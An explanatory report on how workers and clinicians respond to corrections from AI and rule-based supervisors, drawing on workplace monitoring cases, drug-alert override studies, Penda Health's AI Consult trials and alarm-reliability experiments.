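# How people respond to frequent corrections from AI supervisors

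## What is an AI supervisor, and what counts as complying with it?

An AI supervisor is a system that monitors a person's behaviour, judges it against a standard and tells the person to change it. This report calls each such message a correction and uses "alert" for both corrections and other warnings. Employers use AI supervisors in delivery vans, restaurants and factories, and EU rules require one kind, the driver-distraction warning, in new cars. Hospitals have for decades used similar software that warns doctors when an order could cause harm, for instance because two drugs interact badly. Much of that software applies fixed rules and involves no machine learning, but it puts doctors in much the same position as van drivers, because both get many messages, some of them wrong, in the middle of other work. Researchers in medicine and on warnings have long studied whether people keep following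 such messages as the number grows, and the answer depends partly on what counts as following them.

A well-known case from 2026 is Patty, Burger King's AI assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model and speaks to employees through their headsets. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported that the chain was trying it in 500 US restaurants. Workers can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and it warns the manager when the drink machine runs low on Diet Coke. It also detects key words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and shares what it finds with managers. According to Deseret News (2026), the system switches on when a customer pulls into the drive-through and off when the exchange ends. *The Third Performer* (Ko, 2026), a critical column by a workplace safety professional, describes what a worker might hear between cars: that the team's friendliness scores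 this morning were the highest this week. In this example the AI gives praise, and any rebuke may come later from a manager who has seen the scores.

Nissan's factory in Canton, Mississippi, goes further in that direction. According to Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk*, cameras there recognise workers' joints and body angles and flag anyone who bends too far, holds an awkward position too long or departs from the preferred sequence. The standard is Nissan's ideal version of each job, the "golden cycle", which sets the order of the parts, the time the job should take and the worker's movements. Managers and engineers then look into what the cameras flag. They may coach the worker, move the worker to another job or rebuild the workstation, in which case nobody corrects the worker. The system monitors and assesses the work, but any correction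 comes from a person, so Canton has an AI supervisor only if the manager counts as part of it.

### The supervision loop

These systems share a loop that starts with a sensor picking up some trace of what the person does, such as words in a headset, a posture, or the speed of a car. The system's judgement cannot take into account anything the sensor misses, such as a smile when the sensor is a microphone.

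Software then sorts the signal into categories such as "phone use" or "harsh braking". Fortune (2023) reported an Amazon delivery driver's claim that a van camera had mistaken a colleague's beard-scratching for a phone call, which would be a classification error. The same driver complained that sipping coffee at the wheel counted as distraction. In that case the camera had classified the act correctly, and the driver was objecting to the rule. People may call both corrections wrong, but a more accurate camera would prevent only the first.

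A classifier usually outputs a degree of confidence rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the system issues an alert. A lower threshold catches more real danger but produces more false alarms. Thresholds can also apply to a running total. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, describes an app from Drivosity that scores each pizza delivery from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. Corrin Kearney, who drives for a Domino's in North Texas, said the store expected scores above 85.

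The message may come immediately or much later. Netradyne's *Amazon Relay carriers*, a sales page for truck cameras, advertises in-vehicle alerts that "correct risk in the moment". Drivosity's scores appear on a leaderboard at the store, when it is too late for the driver to change how they drove. The person then changes what they are doing, ignores the message or dismisses it. Dismissing a correction or acting against it is an override.

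An AI supervisor usually keeps a record after a worker responds, but accounts differ about what Burger King's record contains. The company told the Associated Press that Patty is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Inc., citing an interview with the company's chief digital officer, reported that managers would be able to score their location's friendliness, while Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* reported that Patty rates the employees themselves. The difference matters to employees because a manager would find it hard to discipline one person over a location's average.

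At the Domino's store, managers write up drivers who score below 85 and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system, according to Kearney. Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's requests for comment. As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up colleagues under a system that Kearney thinks ignores circumstances. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* that employees also say nobody has explained the scores clearly.

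Netradyne (2026) advertises a scheme that pays trucking companies hauling for Amazon an extra $0.01 to $0.04 for each collision-free mile. The bonus depends on collisions, not on the number of alerts. Software is also taking over some of the office work after an event. Lockridge (2026), writing in a trade magazine for truck fleets, described new Netradyne software agents that send drivers recognition and compile reports for their managers. When the next correction comes, the driver remembers how the last one turned out.

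### Advice, acknowledgement and enforced stops

Corrections differ in how much they require of the person. A person can ignore advice and carry on without responding. A mandatory acknowledgement interrupts the work until the person clicks a button or gives a reason, but then lets them proceed as they like. An enforced stop blocks the action, as when an ordering screen prevents a prescriber from submitting a prescription.

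An enforced stop and advice that needs no dismissal produce different compliance statistics even if the message is worded identically. Almost everyone "complies" with an enforced stop unless they find a workaround, so the compliance rate doesn't measure whether anyone agreed. Advice that needs no dismissal leaves no click to count, so researchers have to infer from later behaviour whether the person overrode it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 earlier systematic reviews of alerts for physicians and included only systems that left the clinician free to choose a response. It allowed overrides to include outright dismissal, a limited response and no response at all.

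Drivosity's lock-out is a penalty for trips already driven, though it looks like an enforced stop. Nothing in the app prevents a driver from braking hard. Still, drivers who know they could lose their job over too many low scores do not experience the score as advice. Ko asks more generally whether the human override is "real or symbolic", and says the organisation decides which it is.

### Right alerts, wrong alerts and silence

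To judge a person's response to an alert, we need to know whether the alert was right. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 moments, 20 of which are dangerous. It flags 18 of the dangerous moments and 162 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous moment | Harmless moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 (hits) | 162 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Silence | 2 (misses) | 818 (correct silences) | 820 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

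Compliance means following an alert when it sounds (the top row). Reliance means taking the system's silence as a sign that all is well (the row below). A person can do one without the other. For example, a driver may ignore most of a camera's alerts but still check the mirrors less often, trusting the camera to catch anything serious. In the table, relying on silence is reasonable because 818 of 820 silent moments are harmless, but it would still leave the driver exposed to the hazards missed in the other two.

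The false alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that trigger an alert, here 162 out of 980, or about 17%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. The system therefore stays quiet in about five out of six harmless moments, yet nine out of ten of its alerts are wrong. Engineers who test the system tend to see the false alarm rate, while workers who wear the headset experience the PPV.

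The gap comes from the rarity of danger. With *s* for the share of dangerous moments that the system catches (its sensitivity, 90% here), *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the share of moments that are dangerous,

PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *b* rises from 2% to 20% and the system stays the same, PPV rises from 10% to about 58%. To reach a PPV of 50% at the original 2%, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 17% to under 2% without losing any hits. The same camera can therefore seem sensible on a dangerous route and absurd on a quiet one.

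General accuracy claims do not settle the matter either. Netradyne advertises accuracy of about 99%. If accuracy means the share of all moments judged correctly, a device that never made a sound would score 98% in the example above. If danger came once in a thousand moments, a system that judged 99% of dangerous moments and 99% of harmless ones correctly would still be wrong in about ten alerts out of eleven.

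The denominator of a published figure also needs checking. In their summary of common metrics, Ray and colleagues list the "inappropriate alert rate" and the "false alarm rate" on the same line. The first is the share of all alerts that are false alarms, and the second is the share of all harmless events that trigger one. For the system in the table, the first is 90% and the second is 17%.

### Three things that studies call compliance

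When an alert is correct, a study may count a worker as complying if the worker acknowledges the message, changes the behaviour that the system measures, or achieves the rule's purpose. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and one can increase while another decreases.

Acknowledgement is the easiest response to record but the weakest evidence of compliance. A doctor can click "acknowledge" on an alert and then order the drug anyway, leaving the danger in place. Ray and colleagues treat this as an override because the clinician did not carry out the practice the alert was meant to prompt, but it could look like a success in a log that records only clicks.

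Compliance, as defined above, means changed behaviour, and in most workplaces the system itself measures it. The measured behaviour can differ from the rule's purpose. HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* reports that some Amazon delivery drivers began stopping more than once at a stop sign, first for the camera and then again where they could see round the corner. The second stop makes the crossing safe, but a driver who made only the first would have an equally clean record.

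At the Domino's store, the two can conflict. Kearney said the app may take points off a driver who brakes suddenly to avoid a collision, or who accelerates hard to merge onto a highway. In the first case, complying with the smooth-braking standard would lead to a collision.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to measure, because crashes and injuries are rare and have many causes. Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* reported Amazon's 2021 announcement that stop-sign and signal violations had fallen by 77% and accidents by 48% since cameras went into its vans. The fall in violations is a change in measured behaviour, while the fall in accidents is much closer to what the cameras are for. Both figures are Amazon's own before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the vans or on the routes over the same period could account for part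 of the falls.

### Why an override rate cannot show fatigue

Alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to alerts after heavy exposure to them. A high override rate does not prove fatigue, although people often cite the large share of drug alerts that doctors override as proof that the doctors are fatigued. Suppose one worker heeds the 18 right alerts in the table and dismisses the 162 wrong ones. This worker's override rate is 90%, and every override is appropriate, meaning that the correction was wrong or did not fit the case. A second worker has stopped reading the alerts and obeys every tenth one out of habit. This worker's override rate is also 90%, but on average they heed only about two of the 18 right alerts and override the other 16.

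A single override rate also can't show fatigue, because fatigue is a change over time. A rate of 90% in March is not evidence of fatigue without an earlier rate, such as January's, to compare it with.

Comparing types of alert can help a little in telling whether fatigue explains overrides. Ray and colleagues discuss a study of outpatient prescribing in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They reason that fatigue would push people to dismiss every type at a similar rate, so the pattern points instead to doctors underrating drug interactions in particular, through misjudgement or because the alerts were badly designed. In that case, making those alerts more specific, a standard treatment for fatigue, could do less good than stressing how severe the interactions are, and it could remove needed warnings. However,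 similar override rates across types wouldn't necessarily indicate fatigue, because all the types could be about equally unreliable and the doctors could have noticed.

Medical research has mostly not tried to close these gaps. Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for definitions of alert fatigue with explicit criteria for when it is present. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which measures the supposed cause and not the effect. They then widened their search to any alert statistic. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten reported the override rate, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

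Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained drop in appropriate response rates from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people engage with alerts. They use a baseline because alerts presumably take time to accumulate before they wear anyone down. The drop has to last because a busy season could cause a short dip by itself. The one review with a working definition had instead suggested that future studies look for inappropriate overrides together with separate evidence of mental overload or desensitisation. Ray and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical and in need of testing, and they based it on how the literature describes fatigue, not on data.

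The appropriate response rate can be misleading when most alerts are wrong. If dismissing a false alarm counts as an appropriate response, as it should, then a new worker who obeys all 180 alerts in the example responds appropriately only to the 18 correct ones, or 10%. If the same worker ignores every alert six months later, the rate rises to 90%, even though the worker has stopped listening. Counting responses to correct alerts separately avoids this problem, but someone has to go back through the record and decide which alerts were correct.

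## How often do people follow machine corrections, and are they right to refuse?

Since at least 2000, hospital researchers have sampled the alerts that doctors dismissed while ordering drugs, read the patients' charts and judged whether each dismissal made sense. Medicine therefore has figures for how often doctors override these alerts and how often they are right to.

### How often doctors override

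*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% for alerts about allergies, doses, kidney function and much else. Two other reviews pooled results for drug-interaction alerts alone. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) covered 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated 90% (85% to 95%).

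The two teams pooled different sets of studies, so the ten-point gap does not mean that doctors became more obedient in the meantime. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The 2024 team reported an I² (the share of variation between studies that sampling error cannot explain) of 100%. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' set, individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An average over such a wide range is a poor guide to what will happen at any one hospital.

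Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a much lower rate in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors overrode about 60% of 24,849 alerts. The rate may be lower because the practices' software left out many clinically unimportant warnings, but the practices also differ from the Medina hospital in many other ways, and the 2024 review found that override rates were still high after hospitals had significantly cut the number of alerts.

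Some of the spread also comes from how researchers count overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many doctors accepted an alert and then ordered the same drug for the same patient again. The researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, which a click log alone would have missed. Click logs can also record an override when the alert did change the patient's care. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a doctor may click past an interaction alert and then stop one of the drugs, or order an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) to check for trouble. That may help explain why 88.4% of survey respondents in that study rated the system moderately to very useful, despite a high override rate.

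### When reviewers side with the doctor

The 2020 review also collected the judgments of the people who reread the charts. The table below gives the range across its individual studies, which differs slightly from the ranges in its abstract.

| Type of alert | Overrides as a share of alerts | Overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
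| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts are the easiest to explain. Doctors who overrode allergy alerts often wrote that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, or that the allergy on file was a mistake. Those who overrode duplicate alerts were often switching a patient from one drug to another. In both cases the doctor knew the software's record was out of date or incomplete, and reviewers nearly always agreed with the doctor.

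For interaction and kidney alerts, the share of overrides that reviewers approved ranges from almost none to more than four-fifths, and differences between the alerts cannot explain all of that range. Among interaction alerts, the reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* approved 68.2% of the overrides they examined. Another outpatient study in the 2020 review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered the same years, 2009 to 2011, and found almost the same override rate, 60.2%, but its reviewers approved only 12% of overrides.

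One reason for such gaps is the choice of cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the 68.2% describes the heaviest overriders, not the typical doctor. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of drugs that can damage the kidneys, likewise took 200 of its 300 cases from the heaviest overriders. Its reviewers approved 29.4%.

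The standard of judgement also varies between studies, because each team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and reaches 1 when two raters always agree). This doesn't show that one team would have accepted another's verdicts.

The criteria have to settle whether a doctor's promise is enough to justify an override. In Medina, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). A reviewer can accept such a reason as written or check the chart for the blood test. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues pointed out that these promises require a further step after the doctor has dismissed the alert, and that the alert usually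 gives no way to take that step immediately. Some of the reasons they studied left the matter to another person, who often could not see the reason. Many others stated that the alert was inaccurate.

Reviewers have been least likely to approve of overrides of the most serious alerts. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined a newly installed ordering system in which doctors overrode nearly 96% of alerts, and reviewers found 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode the highest-priority alerts less often, 87% of the time, but reviewers approved only 0.5% of those overrides. More than half of all the alerts were about combining the anti-nausea drug ondansetron with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors overrode 96.5% of these, so much of the overall rate reflects their response to one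 frequently repeated alert.

A doctor can also be right to override a correct alert. For example, a warning about taking two drugs together can be accurate while the patient has no better option than to take both. For *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, researchers at two Saudi hospitals first assessed whether the software had followed its own rule in showing the alert, and then whether the doctor's decision suited the patient.

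Despite the uneven standards, reviewers' judgments of overrides are related to patient harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes an intensive-care study that found 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of that sixfold difference could be hindsight, if reviewers were more likely to fault an override when they saw an injury in the chart. Even so, it is hard to dismiss all the inappropriate overrides as harmless. Such evidence is scarce, and only five of O'Sullivan and colleagues' 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

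Harm from any one drug interaction is rare, which helps explain why doctors can override so many alerts and still often be right. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* identified 37,229 potential interactions in patients' charts at five Australian hospitals, of which 200, or 0.5%, led to harm. A system that flagged every one would have issued about 186 alerts for each interaction that caused harm, so doctors would usually see no harm follow a warning. Alerts have purposes besides preventing injury, though, and 48% of the patients had at least one clinically relevant interaction.

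### AI Consult: a language model reads the notes

Many of the reasons doctors give for overriding the software are facts it could not take into account, such as an outdated medication list or a route of administration that makes the interaction unlikely. A language model can read free text, so it can notice such facts if someone has written them down. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried a language-model tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no doctor to consult.

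In the current design, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record each time the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer may open or ignore, or red for a safety-critical problem. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything. Penda reserved red for probable or serious harm to avoid alert fatigue, yet close to half of visits had at least one red response on the first pass.

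Officers had to click a button to get feedback from the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the redesign. The tool's guidance on managing the patient matched local guidelines in 99% of the records, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes may have needed no change, but Penda's audit of the first version found many cases in which officers did not act on correct and usable feedback.

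The officers ignored a good deal of sound advice but let some harmful advice through, the opposite of what a careful reviewer would do. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, though, the officer's changes removed a risk that had been in the original note.

### The 2025 study and the visits "left in red"

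*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without access to the redesigned tool at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. The researchers work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI paid for the study. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

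A panel of 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The graders did not agree closely on what counted as an error. Their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, far below that of the people who judged drug-alert overrides. They had to judge whether a whole consultation went wrong, which is a broader and vaguer question than whether a doctor had grounds to dismiss one warning.

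The same study has an unusually good measure of whether people acted on corrections. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the tool's last response on any part of the record was still red. An officer who fixed the problem would normally trigger a new check that came back yellow or green. For clinicians without access, Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode", which logged its responses but showed them nothing. This gave a baseline for how many visits would end in red without corrections.

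At first, clinicians who received red alerts left about as many visits in red as those who received none, 35% to 40%. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, and in March they began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate with AI Consult fell to 20%, while the other group stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in February, too small to distinguish from zero, and 12.7% from March.

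Technical fixes may explain part of that improvement. While shadowing clinicians in February, Penda's staff found that the system was often too slow for feedback to arrive in time, and they rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. Early red alerts were also not reliably visible. Because the repairs and the campaign came close together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall from nearly 40% to 20%. The improvement also varied between clinicians. The most responsive tenth went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while the least responsive tenth slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this last group had generally disengaged.

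The share of visits whose first output included a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians were learning.

The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, they found errors in 68%, 54% and 34%. The colours therefore matched the physicians' opinion, except on the choice of tests, where red made no difference. But in the physicians' view, more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis had no serious diagnostic error, so some of those clinicians were presumably right to leave the alert standing. One clinician with a clear case for an override complained that the tool gave a red alert for prescribing injections even after the notes recorded that the patient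 was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

Complying also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap grew with the number of times the tool responded. Patients reported similar recoveries with or without the tool.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial with patient outcomes as its main measure began in the same network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the analysis.

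The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's designers had planned for a tool that would halve failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

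The notes did improve. Among 2,000 records that a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed, those from officers with AI Consult were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics, a habit described in the paper as deeply ingrained. An officer who takes a correction seriously may find it easier to write a fuller note than to send a feverish child home without the usual drug.

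The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts in detail. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% together. It rated another 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 284 of the officers' decisions clinically justified and 716 unjustified.

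The last figure covers all 1,000 decisions, not only refusals, including those in which the officer did everything the tool suggested. Only 232 decisions were outright refusals, so most of the decisions the panel found unjustified, at least 484, involved following the advice in part or in full.

Partial compliance also makes it hard to compare these officers with doctors who see drug alerts. If any uptake counts as compliance, the officers complied with 76.8% of red alerts, far more than doctors do with interaction warnings. If only full uptake counts, they overrode 80.5%, almost exactly O'Sullivan and colleagues' pooled rate for interaction alerts. A drug warning usually concerns one decision, whether to go ahead with the order. A language model's message can contain several points, and an officer may accept a suggested extra blood test but keep the prescription.

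### Good advice that people only partly take

Doctors who dismissed allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were usually right, and a more accurate system would have spared them the interruption. At Penda, the panel judged the advice sound more than nine times out of ten, but officers followed all of it in only one case in five. Removing wrong alerts is clearly worth doing, but the Penda results give reason to doubt that it would bring full compliance by itself.

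Advice can be correct and still not seem worth acting on. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are seldom wrong. She credits a yellow alert with getting her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy whose cold had seemed ordinary, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. But her team may see five or six patients an hour, and acting on a list of sensible extras takes time from the next patient. The panel judged from records, without the patient in the room or others waiting. Some officers may also have known things that weren't in the notes, such as which drugs were in stock. That could make the panel's 71.6% somewhat too high, although nobody has measured by how much.

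Timing is another possible reason. When Penda tested the tool, it learned that officers found it awkward to take back a plan they had already explained to a patient. Some officers also wrote up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so any correction came too late.

Unlike the campaign of March 2025, the trial didn't use incentives or enforcement to promote the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues say that uneven use may have diluted its effect on patients. The flat result on treatment failure could therefore mean that the advice does little for patients in clinics with fairly high standards already, or that it does a fair amount when people follow it. Some officers in the control group had probably also used the tool in the earlier study, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

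These results don't show how alert frequency affects compliance, because the trial did not vary it. All officers in the AI group had the same tool with the same thresholds, and the number of alerts each one saw depended on their patients and their notes. Officers who received many red alerts probably had harder cases or thinner records than those who received few, and either difference could change how they responded to an alert, even without fatigue. The trial ran for twelve weeks, but the published results don't compare how officers responded to their first alerts with how they responded to later ones.

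The 2025 study has the same limit, even though it followed clinicians over time. Penda did not give one group half as many alerts as another, though it did use shadow mode to count the alerts clinicians would have seen without showing them any. Clinicians received about 155,000 responses from the tool in about 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit, and most of the responses did not interrupt anyone. Some clinicians mentioned alert fatigue in the survey. But red alerts became rarer as clinicians changed how they worked, so the frequency was partly a result of compliance. The decline among the least responsive clinicians could be due to fatigue, or they may never have cared much for the tool.

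## Why do responses fade: false alarms, repetition or workload?

The Penda studies left open whether people listen less when corrections come more often. Alarm researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly in laboratories and hospitals, and offer three explanations for why responses fade.

Responses can fade because people stop trusting the alerts. People learn from experience how often alerts are right, and when many are false, they answer the true ones slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Another reason is habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens even if the stimulus is accurate, much as people stop hearing a clock tick. The third is overload, since reading an alert and deciding what to do about it takes time and attention, and a busy person may have little of either.

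Suppose that half of a van camera's alerts are right, and that the company raises the number of alerts from four an hour to twelve without changing that share. If distrust is the only cause of fading responses, drivers will keep answering the same proportion of alerts, because each alert is as believable as before. They might make up their minds about the camera sooner, but they would end up answering the same proportion. If habituation is the cause, that proportion will fall, and it would fall even if every alert were right. If overload is the cause, it will fall among drivers in heavy traffic or behind schedule and change little among drivers with time to spare, at least until the alerts themselves keep everyone busy.

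In real systems, the effects of frequent alerts and false alarms are rarely easy to separate. A designer who lowers the threshold for an alert gets more alerts, and a larger share of them are false, so workers who complain of too many alerts are usually also getting too many wrong ones.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on computer tasks while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they could expect to be true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on response rates.

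Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share *p* of the alarms are true and the person answers a share *r* of them at random, the share of correct decisions is

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

When 25% of alarms are true, matching gives 62.5% correct decisions, while ignoring every alarm gives 75%. Ignoring every alarm may still be reckless, because missing a real danger usually does more harm than a wasted response. If it does *k* times as much harm, answering every alarm does less harm overall than ignoring them all whenever the PPV is above 1/(1 + *k*). At a PPV of 10%, a missed danger would have to do more than nine times as much harm as a wasted response. But no value of *k* makes matching better than both answering every alarm and ignoring every alarm.

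Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that averages can make people look more alike than they are in the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected about six containers of the finished product a minute and showed a red or green light for each. The students could send a container back for rework or let it pass. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the number of faulty containers differed between the five groups, so the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Before the main task, the students practised with feedback and saw a table of the system's exact record.

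By the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. The averages in the less accurate conditions looked much like probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. But of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. The students who mixed their responses mostly answered a larger share of alarms than were true, for example 66% when half were true. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore all alarms and settled on a compromise.

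All-or-nothing responses were much more common in this experiment than in Bliss's. This may be because Manzey and colleagues told students exactly how reliable the system was, which would make the better choice easier to see. Workers with an AI supervisor seldom get this information.

The number of alarms cannot explain these results. Based on the system's hit rate and false alarm rate, the group with a PPV of 10% got about 42 alarms per 100 containers and the group with a PPV of 90% got about 73. The 10% group ignored the most alarms even though it heard the fewest. Habituation might still appear over months, but the experiment could not test this because its two blocks lasted about 13 minutes each.

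### When people can check the alarm

In the other three experiments, the students could find out whether an alarm was true. The 80 students in the second experiment could open a display that always showed the real state of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, and they could not order chemicals during that time. Checking became the most common response at every PPV (the share of alarms that were true) from 10% to 70%. In the two groups with the least accurate alarms, no student ignored as many as 90% of them, and only two ignored more than half in the second block.

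Students with the least accurate alarms made the best decisions about them, because they checked more of them and a check always gave the right answer. Students were right about 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, and 82% when it was 70%. But checking reduced their work on the other task. In the three groups with a PPV of 50% or less, students ordered about 19% fewer chemicals than their counterparts in the first experiment.

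The students were also more willing to risk a needless response than a missed fault, although the experiment penalised both equally. At a PPV of 10% they checked almost every alarm, while at 90% they obeyed many without checking. Uncertainty was the same at both levels, since assuming that every alarm was false at 10%, or true at 90%, would be right nine times out of ten.

Making alarms harder to check changed little. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth, Manzey and colleagues went back to the check from the second experiment and gave 60 students a third task, refilling coolant tanks. When only 10% of alarms were correct, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were correct, students obeyed most alarms without checking. At 30% and 50%,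 checking was still the main response.

Extra work therefore made students check less and act on what they already believed about the alarm, so they complied less with a bad system and more with a good one. By the same logic, a busy worker whose AI supervisor is right 70% of the time might obey more of its wrong corrections than a worker with time to think.

People can often easily check corrections about their own behaviour. A driver flagged by a camera for holding a phone knows at once whether the flag is correct, but someone given a low friendliness score has no similar way to check it. If the laboratory results carry over, false corrections should reduce compliance less when people can immediately see that they are false, because people can ignore those without also ignoring the true ones.

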